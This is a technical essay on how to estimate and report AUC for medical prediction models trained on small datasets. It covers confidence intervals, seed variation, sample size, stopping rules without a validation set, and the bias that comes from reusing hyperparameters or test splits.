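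It also applies only to the comparison with healthy people. When Kolev and colleagues repeated the selection procedure and tested it on intensive care patients with and without sepsis, the AUC was 0.73.

In an extreme case, a five-gene model for heart muscle injury after blood flow returns had an AUC of 1.0 with four positive samples and eight controls. Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in their commentary on *Identification of diagnostic genes for myocardial ischemia reperfusion injury*, point out that the original study did not make clear whether this AUC came from a separate test set, from cross-validation or from the same samples used to choose the genes.

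If the 12 samples were independent and the model fixed in advance, a useless model would have a 1 in 495 chance of ranking all four positives above all eight controls, so a perfect AUC would be real evidence that the model had learned something. Kolev and colleagues' method would still give a lower limit of just 0.47, because the samples form only four separate positive-control pairs. If the genes were chosen on the same samples, the AUC is almost no evidence that the model learned anything. Among 10,000 genes unrelated to the injury, about 20 would by chance be more active in all four positive samples than in all eight controls. The samples also weren't independent, since they came from children's heart operations at three points in time and each child served as their own control.

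### Test patients, training patients and seeds

A study's AUC would change if the researchers tested different patients, trained on different patients or used a different seed. The Hanley–McNeil, DeLong and bootstrap intervals for a single test set treat the network as fixed, so they include only the variation from testing different patients.

This is the right interval for a hospital that wants to use this particular network, but it is too narrow for a claim about the method, such as "a network trained on 140 patients can detect this disease". André and colleagues also distinguish the uncertainty of a trained model from that of the whole learning procedure.

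In simulations, Kampf and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with 100 predictors to 800 patients and tested them on 200. The true model had an AUC of 0.74, but the fitted models averaged only 0.68 because they had too little training data. DeLong's confidence interval contained the fitted model's own AUC in 95% of the simulations, but it contained the true model's AUC of 0.74 in only 68%.

The choice of training patients can also change which inputs a model uses without changing its AUC, and no interval calculated from the test set can reveal this. Kolev and colleagues repeated their whole gene selection on 200 bootstrap resamples of the training patients. The AUC against healthy volunteers was 1.000 in 199 of them. A typical signature had six genes, but 109 different genes appeared in at least one signature.

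Variation from the seed can be measured just by training the same network repeatedly with different seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collected results from studies that did this. The standard deviation of the performance score ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. The highest value was for a network that detected lymph node metastases, trained on 274 cases and tested on 91. Combining several networks into an ensemble reduced that standard deviation to 0.005.

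Seed variation of 0.024 adds little to a test-set standard error of 0.089, since adding their variances gives a combined standard error of 0.092. But the classification studies that Sanchez and colleagues cite had hundreds of training cases, and a network trained on 28 positive patients may well vary more. If the seed also determines which patients go into the test set, changing it changes the training patients, the test patients and the randomness in training all at once.

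### Claims that one model is better than another

Random seeds matter more when comparing models, because the differences between them are often only a few hundredths. Networks with similar validation scores can behave differently on new data, which Sanchez and colleagues call "underspecification". They built on a method by Christodoulou and colleagues for estimating the probability that the model with the higher reported score is actually worse. Christodoulou and colleagues had found that this probability exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers, without taking seeds into account.

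Sanchez and colleagues added seed variation with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each model's accuracy. In their simulations, a six-point difference in accuracy had more than a 5% probability of being a false claim if the test set had fewer than 300 cases. Differences of about one point were unreliable at any test set size, because seed variation in the two models gives their difference a standard deviation of 0.014, which is larger than one point and doesn't shrink with more test patients. These results are for accuracy, and Sanchez and colleagues think the results may overstate the problem for large test sets because the assumed seed variation comes from fairly small datasets.

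Even without seed variation, a small test set is rarely enough to distinguish two AUCs. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a one-sided test needs 176 positive and 176 negative patients per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90. Testing both models on the same patients reduces the number needed, but 12 positive patients would still be too few.

### How large a test set should be

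The usual rule of thumb for external validation is at least 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the sample size for the specific model instead. For the AUC, they suggest a standard error of at most 0.0255, which gives a 95% interval about 0.1 wide. They calculate the sample size with Newcombe's formula, using the expected AUC and the share of patients with the outcome.

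One example is a model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted with covid-19. Its expected AUC is 0.77, and the outcome occurs in 43% of patients. Estimating the AUC precisely enough requires 347 patients, 149 of them with the outcome. Estimating the calibration slope precisely enough requires 949 patients, 408 of them with the outcome, so a study that estimates both needs 949.

For a disease that affects 20% of patients and a model with an AUC of 0.80, Newcombe's formula requires about 470 test patients, 95 of them positive, to estimate the AUC with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05. The Hanley–McNeil formula requires about 600, with 120 positive, because it assumes that positive patients' scores are more spread out than negative patients', while Newcombe's treats the two groups alike. Both formulas require more than twice as many positive patients as the 40 in the whole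 200-patient study.

Researchers who cannot recruit more patients can instead calculate how precise a test on their existing dataset would be, as Riley and colleagues recommend. With an expected AUC of 0.80, testing on 60 of the 200 patients gives a Hanley–McNeil interval about 0.32 wide. Testing on 100 narrows it to 0.25 but leaves 20 positive patients for training instead of 28. Cross-validation avoids this trade-off by testing every patient once, although its intervals are harder to calculate because the models share training patients.

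## When to stop training without a validation set

The researchers in the 200-patient study have no validation set to show when to stop training, so they can only monitor the network's performance on the training patients.

Most networks that predict a yes/no outcome minimize cross-entropy loss. A positive patient adds −ln(score) to the loss and a negative patient adds −ln(1 − score). A network that gives everyone the average risk of 20% has a mean loss of 0.50. The loss drops quickly in the first epochs, as the network picks up features that many positive patients share. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that networks tend to learn essential features first, because these reduce the loss most, and only later "fake features" that do not generalize.

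Neither the training loss nor the apparent AUC shows when the network begins to memorize patients. After a while, most of the remaining loss comes from a few unusual patients, and the network can reduce it only by fitting whatever sets their scans apart, perhaps a patch of noise or the angle of the patient's head. The apparent AUC reaches 1.0 once every positive patient scores higher than every negative one. The loss keeps falling as the scores move toward 0 and 1, from 0.11 when every score is 0.1 from the correct answer to 0.01 when every score is 0.01 away.

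In the classic demonstration of this problem, Zhang and colleagues (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016) replaced the true labels in a standard image dataset with random ones and trained several standard networks without changing their size or hyperparameters. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but their error on test images was no better than chance. With real labels, the same networks had low error on both training and test images (*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, 2026). A network can therefore reach a training loss near zero whether it has learned the disease or nothing useful. A loss near zero is also not a reason to stop, since a network can fit every training case and still predict well.

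### Error that rises and then falls again

Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error can fall, rise and fall again as training continues, especially when some of the training labels are wrong. This pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, makes guessing a stopping point riskier than it would be if the error on new patients always fell to a single minimum and then rose.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, explain it by the different speeds at which a model learns different things. They start with linear regression trained in small steps, where each feature adds the following amount to the error:

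U(t) = s²θ²(1 − ηs²)²ᵗ + (v/n)[1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ]²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | Number of training steps so far |
| s² | Variance of the feature |
| θ | The feature's true coefficient |
| η | Step size (learning rate) |
| v | Variance of the noise in the outcome |
| n | Number of training cases |

The first term is the part of the feature's effect that the model has not learned yet, and it shrinks with every step. The second is the noise the model has fitted while learning the feature, and it grows toward v/n. Their sum is U-shaped, and its minimum comes earlier for features with larger variance.

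In one of their examples, two features start with the same unlearned error of 2.25, but their standard deviations are 1 and 0.15. With a step size of 0.05, less than 1% of the first feature's unlearned error remains after 50 steps, compared with 89% of the second's. The second takes about 2,000 steps to reach 1%. In between, noise absorbed through the first feature can raise the total error before learning the second feature lowers it again. The noise term is inversely proportional to n, so the rise should be larger with fewer training cases.

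The formula holds only when there are many more cases than features, so it is just an analogy for a network trained on 140 scans. But Heckel and Yilmaz found the same pattern in two image networks whose layers learned at different speeds. Adjusting the step size for each layer removed the double descent and reduced the error at the best stopping point. Researchers without validation data have no good way to choose those step sizes.

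It is also hard to predict which networks will behave this way. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), which used images with 20% wrong labels, only networks above a certain width showed epoch-wise double descent. Heckel and Yilmaz argue that small models can show it too. Neither study used clinical data with a few dozen positive cases, so it is unclear how common the effect is in such data.

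### What a very small validation set can do

The researchers could keep 30 of their 140 training patients, 6 of them positive, as a validation set and use the epoch with the highest AUC on those 30. This would remove a fifth of the positive cases from training. The validation AUC would also be imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.12 at an AUC of 0.80. Some of that error cancels when they compare two epochs on the same patients, but a single positive patient moving past six negative ones in the ranking changes the AUC by 0.04, which could easily exceed the real difference between the epochs.

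Even a much larger validation set can mislead. In *Learning from few examples*, Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2022) trained a large pretrained network to predict sex from photographs of the retina. They trained for up to 300 epochs and kept the version from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. On their smallest dataset, five runs all had a validation AUC of 0.81, but their test AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.69.

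| Dataset | Validation patients | Median validation AUC | Median test AUC | Epochs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, 853 patients | 107 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 37 to 109 |
| Vancouver, 1,248 patients | 187 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 6 to 63 |
| Public images, normal eyes | 294 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 21 to 66 |
| Public images, poor ones removed | 258 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 4 to 30 |

Berk and colleagues attribute the gap of 0.13 to overfitting to the validation patients. Chance probably contributed too, since the 107 validation patients may have been easier to classify than the 106 test patients. The test AUCs are fair estimates in either case.

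The measure that researchers track on the validation set also matters. In the retinal study, the validation loss rose for most of the training while accuracy and AUC improved. Berk and colleagues explain that the networks grew more confident, and that cross-entropy penalizes a few confident mistakes heavily. If a positive patient's score moves from 0.4 to 0.99, that patient's loss falls by 0.9, but if it moves to 0.01, the loss rises by 3.7. A rule based on the validation loss would therefore have kept much earlier epochs than the rule based on accuracy. *Don't stop me now* (2026) argues more generally that the choice of validation measure effectively decides which network researchers end up with.

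There is still a good argument for having a validation set. In *Quantity versus Diversity*, Poziomska, Dovgialo and colleagues (2024) trained networks to separate normal from abnormal EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). In some networks, the validation and test AUCs dropped sharply at certain epochs, so a run that ended on one of them would have produced a bad network. They give this as one reason they could not fix the number of epochs in advance and instead kept the epoch with the highest validation AUC.

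Their smallest dataset had 2,993 recordings, which left about 500 for each validation set, half of them abnormal. Six positive patients are too few to pick the best of 50 epochs, but they would usually be enough to notice a fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.50. Without validation patients, researchers discover such a failure only when they score the test set. If they then retrain and score it again, they are using the test set to choose the network.

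### A number of epochs fixed in advance

The simplest way to stop training without a validation set is to fix the number of epochs in advance and keep the final network. The number usually comes from earlier work on other patients, for whom the best number may have been higher or lower. A poor choice produces a poor network, but it does not inflate the test AUC.

The best recent evidence for this approach comes from *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026). Competing risks models predict one event, such as death from breast cancer, when another, such as death from a different cause, can happen first. Sierra and colleagues used data on 1,936 breast cancer patients, about 640 of whom died of the disease. They trained two kinds of network, either for 300 epochs or until the validation loss had not improved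 for 20 epochs.

| Network | Stopping | AUC at five years | Brier score at five years (lower is better) | C-index over the whole follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSurv | 300 epochs | 0.74 | 0.129 | 0.68 |
| DeSurv | Early stopping | 0.70 | 0.147 | 0.65 |
| DeepHit | 300 epochs | 0.73 | 0.131 | 0.63 |
| DeepHit | Early stopping | 0.72 | 0.135 | 0.67 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes, and the C-index measures ranking, much like the AUC. Training for a fixed number of epochs did better than early stopping on everything except DeepHit's C-index. Sierra and colleagues expected this exception, because DeepHit's loss includes a ranking term and early stopping uses the loss. They suggest that early stopping did worse elsewhere because it favored hyperparameters that lowered each network's loss rather than the prediction error they wanted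 to minimize.

This is weak support for a study with 28 positive patients. The result comes from one dataset with nine predictors, and the confidence intervals for DeSurv's AUC overlap (0.70 to 0.78 against 0.63 to 0.77). Sierra and colleagues also still needed validation patients to choose among 18 combinations of settings for DeSurv and ten for DeepHit. Some of these combinations included strong penalties, which could have compensated for training too long. So their result is evidence that a fixed number of epochs can work in a network with tuned hyperparameters, but it provides little evidence about a network with no tuning.

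### Rules based on the training loss

Researchers can also stop when the training loss falls below a preset value, such as 0.1, or when it stops falling. This lets the length of training adapt to the data, but it assumes that two networks with the same training loss have memorized their patients to a similar degree. Zhang and colleagues showed this to be false by training networks on random labels. Waiting for the loss to stop falling is riskier, because by then the network may have memorized every patient.

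*Don't stop me now* warns that stopping rules based only on training data can bias the choice of model and inflate estimates of its performance. If researchers score the test patients only once, these rules cannot inflate the test AUC, but they can pick a poor epoch. The training loss is more useful as a check that training worked than as a stopping rule. If it is still near 0.50 after 50 epochs, the network has learned little beyond the average risk.

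### Stopping when the gradients look like noise

Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, get more out of the training patients by looking at the gradient. For each patient, the gradient has one number per weight, which measures how that patient's loss would change if the weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight according to the average over patients. Early on, most patients' gradients point the same way. Later they largely cancel, and the average that remains may be no bigger than chance would produce in a sample of that size. The rule is to stop when

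1 − (M/D) × Σₖ (gₖ²/vₖ) > 0

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | Number of training patients (or patients per batch, when training in batches) |
| D | Number of weights |
| gₖ | Average gradient for weight k |
| vₖ | Variance of the gradient for weight k between patients |

Even if the gradient for weight k were zero in the whole population, its average over M patients, gₖ, would vary by chance with variance vₖ/M, so M × gₖ²/vₖ would average about 1. Training stops when the mean of this ratio over all weights falls below 1.

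Suppose one weight's gradients have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the 140 training patients. If their average is 0.1, the ratio is 140 × 0.01/0.25 = 5.6, and the gradients still favor changing the weight in one direction. If the average is 0.03, the ratio is 0.5, which is no more than noise would produce.

Mahsereci and colleagues tested the rule in a setting similar to the 200-patient study. They fitted a logistic regression with 496 features to 200 cases from a breast cancer dataset and kept 369 others for testing. When they set aside 60 of the 200 for validation, the validation loss fell throughout training, so it could not be used to choose a stopping point. The gradient rule stopped slightly too early, but because it allowed training on all 200 cases, the test loss at that point was lower than any they reached with 140.

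The advantage is smaller when there is plenty of data. On handwritten digits, with 10,000 validation images, the gradient rule matched or beat stopping with the validation set in three runs trained in batches. In a fourth run, which used the whole training set at each step, the rule stopped too early and the test loss was 0.12 instead of 0.09.

The rule assumes that training reaches a better network before it reaches the one that fits the training data best. If the network would never have overfitted, the rule stops training too early. The rule also averages over all the weights, which makes sense only if they settle at about the same speed. Mahsereci and colleagues reduce this problem by computing the ratio separately for each layer, but Heckel and Yilmaz also attribute double descent to layers learning at different speeds. Finally, there must be enough gradients for their average to be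 roughly normally distributed. With 28 positive patients, a few unusual ones could dominate the average.

This method would be risky for medical researchers because the experiments measured loss, not AUC, and none involved a network trained on scans with a few dozen positive cases. *ScoreStop* (2026) presents a newer gradient-based test, but its experiments still set aside validation data. Stopping on the validation loss mostly beat it when the rule allowed many rounds without improvement.

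### Choosing an epoch on unlabeled patients

Hospitals often have many unlabeled scans. *AUCp* (Siddiquee, Rafsani and colleagues, 2026) uses them to choose an epoch for networks that learn only from normal scans and flag anything unusual. It calculates an ordinary AUC with the normal training scans as negatives and all the unlabeled scans as positives, even though many of those are normal, and keeps the epoch where this pseudo-AUC is highest.

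If a share ρ of the unlabeled patients are normal, and they resemble the normal training patients, the pseudo-AUC equals (1 − ρ) × AUC + ρ/2. With half the unlabeled patients normal, a rise in the true AUC from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the pseudo-AUC from 0.65 to 0.70. With 80% normal, as in the 200-patient study, the same rise moves it only from 0.56 to 0.58, which is easy to miss in a small sample. As abnormal scans become rarer, the pseudo-AUC approaches 0.5 for every network.

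Siddiquee and colleagues compared the chosen epoch with the last one for a range of methods on seven public image datasets. The chosen epoch was usually better, sometimes by a lot. One method's AUC on chest X-rays rose from 0.61 to 0.73, though another's on brain tumors fell from 0.87 to 0.81. However, they chose the epoch using the test images, though not their labels. They avoided this problem in their tests on Alzheimer's disease by making the choice on one group of patients and testing on another. There, compared with choosing the network that generated the most realistic images, their approach raised one method's AUC from 0.49 to 0.60 and a better method's from 0.64 to 0.66.

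The method would probably fail for an ordinary classifier trained on 112 negative and 28 positive patients. As the network memorizes the negative training patients, their scores fall toward 0 while new negative patients score higher, so overfitting raises the pseudo-AUC. Siddiquee and colleagues discuss this case and rule it out by assuming a large and representative set of normal scans. Researchers with spare negative patients could hold some out of training and compute the pseudo-AUC with those as the negatives, but they would also need unlabeled patients who are not in the test set.

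### Averaging and regularization

The remaining substitutes are meant to make the stopping point matter less. One is to average the network's weights over the last several epochs, for example epochs 41 to 50. This should smooth out jumps like those in the EEG study if the averaged networks are similar. It does not help if the network was already overfitting by epoch 41.

Another option is to train several networks with different seeds and average their predictions. Berk and colleagues trained 20 networks on their larger Vancouver dataset and combined the ten with the highest validation AUCs. The combination had a test AUC of 0.72, against a median of 0.69 for the ten individual networks. Its confidence interval ran from 0.67 to 0.77, so the gain could be partly luck. A team without a validation set would have to average all 20, since it has no legitimate way to pick the best ten. Averaging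 cancels errors that differ between seeds, but not those that come from training every network on the same 28 positive patients.

Researchers can also regularize more heavily by penalizing large weights, switching off random parts of the network during training (dropout) or randomly altering the images. Zhang and colleagues found that such measures can help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions on new data. Berk and colleagues randomly rotated, cropped and flipped their images, but their networks still reached near-perfect scores on the training set. Regularization also replaces one unknown setting with another, its strength.

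Freezing a pretrained encoder and training only a penalized logistic regression on its output removes the need to choose when to stop. The software runs until it reaches the single minimum of the penalized loss, so the number of steps no longer matters. The strength of the penalty still matters, although too strong a penalty tends to harm calibration more than AUC.

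## Reusing hyperparameters from earlier studies

Researchers without a validation set usually take the number of epochs, the learning rate and the strength of any penalty from an earlier study. This can bias the test AUC, depending mainly on which patients' outcomes the earlier researchers looked at when choosing those settings.

| Where the settings came from | Could the choice depend on the present test patients? | Effect on the test AUC |
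|---|---|---|
| Unrelated patients or images | No | None on average, though the network may be worse than a tuned one |
| The same cohort, or one that shares patients with it | Yes, if shared patients are now in the test set | Probably too high |
| A public dataset with a fixed test set | Yes, if anyone kept a setting because it scored well there | Too high by an unknown amount |
| Earlier work, with changes made after seeing test results | Yes | Too high |

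### Settings from unrelated data

If the earlier researchers tuned the hyperparameters on patients from elsewhere, the 60 test patients in the 200-patient study cannot have influenced those settings. The only remaining question is how well the settings suit the new data.

Hyperparameters that work well on one task often work on others, but not reliably. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) tested 200 combinations of settings on several large training tasks. Eight of the 200 reached the target error on an MRI reconstruction task. Three of those eight also reached the target on another task, and one did so on two others. For one image classifier, only two of the 200 worked, but both also worked on two other tasks.

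Developers of software for tabular data look for settings that do well across many datasets. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers score every combination of settings on every dataset, then build a list by repeatedly adding the combination that most improves the average result. The software package AutoGluon uses such a list, drawn from 1,310 combinations and 200 datasets, as its default. A user still needs validation data to choose among the entries. A study without validation data could use only the first entry, which has the best average score.

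### Settings tuned on the same patients

Suppose the "previous work" in the 200-patient study used the same 200 patients, with 140 for tuning and 60 for testing. If the researchers now make a new random split of the same sizes, about 42 of the new test patients will come from the earlier 140, and their outcomes helped to choose the settings. Keeping the old split would avoid this, provided that nobody used the old test patients to choose anything. If the earlier study tuned by cross-validation on all 200, any test set drawn from these patients would have the same problem.

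The bias is probably smaller than if the researchers had tuned on the 60 test patients directly, because settings that suit all 200 patients are not fitted specifically to chance patterns in those 60. Readers cannot calculate the size of the bias from the published paper.

Xu, Coen-Pirani and Jiang (2023), in *Empirical Study of Overfitting in Deep Learning for Predicting Breast Cancer Metastasis*, used 4,189 patient records to study 11 hyperparameters of a neural network. They state that their base values came from the best model in their own earlier grid search, which tries every combination of listed values. That search is probably the one in Jiang and Xu (2022), *Deep Learning and Machine Learning with Grid Search*, which also predicted metastasis from clinical records, and the two studies may well share patients. Any overlap matters little for Xu and colleagues, who were comparing settings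 with each other, but it would matter to anyone who copied their values and then reported a test AUC on the same records.

### Inherited splits and public test sets

Researchers sometimes reuse an earlier study's training-test split as well as its hyperparameters. In *MV-CVIB*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2023) used gut bacteria to distinguish nine patients whose colorectal cancer had spread from seven whose cancer had not. They put 80% of the patients in the training set and used the same random seed as DeepMicro, an earlier method for predicting disease from gut bacteria. They wrote that this "guarantees a fair random training-test split".

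Copying the seed didn't help with these 16 patients, because a seed reproduces a split only if the patients and their order are the same, but it did no harm either. The small test set is a bigger problem, since 20% of 16 is three or four patients. Cui and colleagues report an AUC of 0.917, which no single test set of that size can produce. The closest possible values are 0.875 and 1, so 0.917 must be an average over several tests.

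Cui and colleagues used the same scheme on a public cohort of 121 people, 48 of them with cancer, which DeepMicro's developers had also used. If the order of the patients matched too, both studies tested on the same 24 or so people. That makes the comparison between the two methods fairer. But if the test set happened to be easy, every group that copies the split would get the same easy test set, and any choice DeepMicro's developers made after seeing their test results would carry over. There is no evidence that they made such a choice. The review *Mathematical-based microbiome analytics for clinical translation* describes DeepMicro as choosing its hyperparameters by cross-validation.

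*Predicted meta-omics*, a later microbiome study, also fixed its seeds in advance, but it used ten seeds to make ten splits, which reduced the dependence on one lucky split. It kept all samples from one patient on the same side of each split.

Many more groups have worked with ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from about 30,000 patients. In many early studies, X-rays from one patient could be in both the training and test sets. Its creators later released an official split by patient, and one group's average AUC fell by roughly 3 percent when they switched to it. In *SwinCheX*, Taslimi, Taslimi and colleagues (2022) warn that a problem remains with the official split, because earlier groups used detailed training recipes without explaining them, such as halving the learning rate after three epochs without improvement and stopping after ten. They think these recipes fit the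 validation images too closely and "may have also been optimized" for the official test images.

They offer no evidence that anyone tuned on the test images, so this is only a possibility, but their own paper shows how it could happen. They chose the epoch on validation images but reported test results for several versions of their network. The best version, whose final section had three layers, reached an average AUC of 0.810, against a previous record of 0.799. The paper does not make clear whether they chose the three layers on validation or test images. If they used the test images, a group that copies the design and reports on the official split is using a design chosen on its own test images.

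The danger of reusing a test set may be modest when the set is large. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) cites an analysis of Kaggle, a website for prediction contests where entrants repeatedly see their scores on a public test set. The analysis found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But Kaggle's test sets usually have thousands of cases, and the same number of evaluations on a test set of 24 people would leave much more room for chance.

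### Settings adjusted after seeing results

A paper may describe its settings as inherited even though the researchers changed one or two of them. This does no harm if their reason had nothing to do with test performance. *Predicted meta-omics*, for example, used default settings for all its comparison models except one network, and reported changing some of that network's settings to shorten the running time.

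Changing settings after a disappointing result is riskier. In the throat photograph study, the researchers cut the learning rate after a pilot run because of the validation loss. A team without a validation set would have to judge the same pilot on either the training patients or the test patients. If it uses the training patients, it will tend to pick settings that overfit, but the test AUC will remain unbiased. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes choosing settings on training data as a more extreme and direct form of the usual problem with tuning. If the team uses the test patients, the test AUC will be too high, and the bias will grow with the number of versions it tries.

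*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* is mainly about choices in preparing the data, which researchers can over-tune just as they can over-tune algorithm hyperparameters. The phrase "as in our previous work" may cover the learning rate but not the image size, the cropping or the rule for discarding poor scans. Undisclosed changes are hard to document because they leave no trace in the published paper.

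### Why settings do not carry over to smaller samples

Even settings from unrelated data can fail if the earlier study was much larger. Training updates the weights once per batch, so the number of updates depends on the number of patients. With 10,000 training cases and a batch size of 32, one epoch has 313 batches, so 50 epochs make 15,650 updates.

| Training cases | Updates per epoch | Updates in 50 epochs | Epochs needed for 15,650 updates |
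|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 313 | 15,650 | 50 |
| 140 | 5 | 250 | 3,130 |
| 100 | 4 | 200 | 3,913 |

Training for 50 epochs on 140 patients therefore gives the network about a sixtieth as many updates as the earlier network got. If the researchers keep the number of updates the same, the network trains on each of the 28 positive scans 3,130 times, rather than 50, and will probably memorize them.

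Xu and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic. Their networks did worse with larger batches, but training for more epochs at the larger batch sizes recovered some of the lost performance.

Many recipes change the learning rate during training, often based on the number of updates. Xu and colleagues started at 0.005 with a decay setting of 0.01, which in Keras divides the starting rate by 1 + 0.01 × the number of updates so far. Each training run used about 3,350 patients in batches of 10 for 100 epochs, or 33,600 updates, so the rate ended at about 0.000015. With 140 patients, the same settings give 1,400 updates and a final rate of 0.00033, about 22 times as high.

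The best learning rate also depends on other settings. Xu and colleagues got their highest test AUCs by combining a low learning rate with high momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, but those networks also overfitted heavily. When they varied the learning rate alone, rates between 0.05 and 0.1 gave the best balance of test AUC and overfitting. These rates were 10 to 20 times the value they had taken from their own earlier search. For a later study in *Deep Learning*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed a new three-stage grid search.

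A study can also reuse an earlier study's procedure for choosing a hyperparameter, rather than the chosen value. Romero, Interian and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted transfer learning to improve performance in small medical physics datasets*, started training at a very low learning rate, raised it at every update, and used the rate with the lowest loss as the maximum for the actual training run. This method needs data only from training patients, but the loss will be noisy with five batches per epoch.

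Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. At a constant learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.05, weight decay alone would shrink a weight to 46% of its original size over 15,650 updates, but only to 99% over 250. The copied setting would therefore do almost nothing in the small study, where the penalty matters more.

The right penalty strength also depends on the sample size. Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021) explain in *To tune or not to tune* that a ridge penalty, which penalizes the squared coefficients, is equivalent to a prior belief about how large the effects are. A 95% prior probability that each predictor's odds ratio lies between 1/4 and 4 corresponds to a penalty of 2 when the log-likelihood is summed over patients. Most network software averages the loss over patients instead, so the equivalent penalty is 2/10,000 = 0.0002 with 10,000 patients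 and 2/140 = 0.014 with 140.

The same effect also affects ordinary cross-validation. *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* points out that cross-validation chooses the penalty for models trained on only part of the data, so the penalty is too strong for the final model trained on all of it. Conversely, a penalty tuned on 10,000 patients is too weak for a model trained on 140.

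Researchers often balance the classes by giving each positive patient more weight in the loss. If 2% of patients in the earlier study were positive, the balancing class weight was 49, but in the 200-patient study it is 4. A well-fitted network trained with a weight of 49 overstates the odds of disease 49-fold, so a patient with a true risk of 20% gets a score of 92%. That alone does not change the AUC. But the 28 positive training patients would also outweigh the 112 negative ones by 12 to one, and the network would learn mostly from the peculiarities of those 28.

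**Batch composition.** With 20% positives, a batch of 32 has six or seven positive patients on average and almost always at least one. A batch of eight has none about 17% of the time, and those updates only push scores down. At 2% prevalence, about half of all batches of 32 have none. To avoid this, researchers may fill half of each batch with positives. In the 200-patient study, the network would then train on each positive scan about 143 times in 50 epochs, and on each negative scan only 36 times.

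### Evidence on default and tuned settings

Romero and colleagues come closest to testing whether hyperparameters still work with a smaller sample. They trained networks on 50 to 2,000 chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14. Because tuning took so long, they tuned hyperparameters only with 2,000 training images and reused them for all the smaller sets. With 50 images, a network pretrained on chest X-rays with other diseases reached an AUC of 0.80 for emphysema. In two of their four tasks, however, no network exceeded an AUC of 0.70 with fewer than 2,000 images.

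Romero and colleagues also found that training choices mattered far more in small sets. Below 2,000 images, good choices about pretraining, dropout, the learning rate schedule and which layers to train raised the AUC by more than 15%. Above 35,000, the settings needed little or no adjustment. Small studies, which most need to copy settings, are therefore also the most sensitive to them. Romero and colleagues did not tune separately at 50 images, so how much performance is lost there by reusing the settings from 2,000 images remains unknown. They also had validation images throughout and used them to decide when to stop training.

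Xu and colleagues measured how much the test AUC changed as they varied each of the 11 hyperparameters. It changed by 0.33 with the learning rate, 0.27 with the decay and 0.24 with the L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights. It changed by only 0.01 with the number of hidden layers. Overfitting, which they defined as the relative gap between training and test AUC, depended most on the decay, the learning rate and the batch size. These figures partly reflect the ranges they tested, which included learning rates up to 0.4. That is 80 times their base value, and few researchers would copy a value that extreme.

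For simpler models, how researchers tune has much less effect on the AUC. Dunias, Van Calster and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of hyperparameter tuning procedures for clinical prediction models*, simulated patients with eight predictors and compared ways of tuning three kinds of penalized regression and random forests. They set the sample size to the minimum from Riley and colleagues' formula, half of it or twice it, and tested each model on 100,000 new patients. One popular procedure is the one-standard-error rule, which takes the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the best. These are the results for 408 patients, about 122 of them with the outcome:

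| Model | Tuning | Mean AUC | Median calibration slope (1 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 5-fold cross-validation | 0.742 | 1.11 |
| Ridge regression | The same with the one-standard-error rule | 0.742 | 2.05 |
| Lasso regression | 5-fold cross-validation | 0.741 | 1.05 |
| Lasso regression | The same with the one-standard-error rule | 0.734 | 1.66 |
| Random forest | 5-fold cross-validation | 0.725 | 1.14 |
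| Random forest | The same with the one-standard-error rule | 0.722 | 1.29 |

A slope of 2 means that the predicted risks are far too close to the average. The differences in calibration were larger in smaller samples and with rarer outcomes. Dunias and colleagues did not test neural networks. A network's settings also determine what it learns, so tuning probably matters more for its AUC.

Their study compared tuning methods but did not include a penalty fixed in advance. Šinkovec and colleagues included one, for ridge regression with 100 to 1,000 patients, and found that it gave more stable coefficients and predictions than tuning. In one illustration, they simulated 500 datasets, each with 100 patients, about ten of them with the outcome, and a single yes/no predictor. Tuning picked the weakest penalty on the list in 42% of the datasets and the strongest in 38%. The middle half of the calibration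 slopes ranged from 0.07 to 18.4 with tuning, and from 0.6 to 1.6 with a penalty fixed using the odds-ratio belief described above.

Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed tuning runs from seven large benchmarks, which included neural networks. In 38.5% of the runs, tuning never found settings that beat the starting ones by more than 0.001 on test data. In about 10% of the others, the settings that scored best on validation data did worse on test data than the starting ones. They analyzed ten yes/no prediction tasks in more detail. The odds that tuning would pass over better settings it had already found were about three times as high for a neural network as for penalized regression, and about twice as high with 500 cases as with 5,000. The analysis did not go below 500 cases, where tuning would probably be even less reliable.

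The most direct test with medical images supports fixed settings. In *Few-Shot, Now for Real*, Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on top of frozen pretrained encoders, using one to 16 labeled images per class. They fixed all the settings, including a training length of 300 updates for any number of images. Adding a few validation images to the training set improved the classifier more than using them to tune it. However, the comparison used equal numbers of images per class, and a classifier on a frozen encoder has less to tune than a full network.

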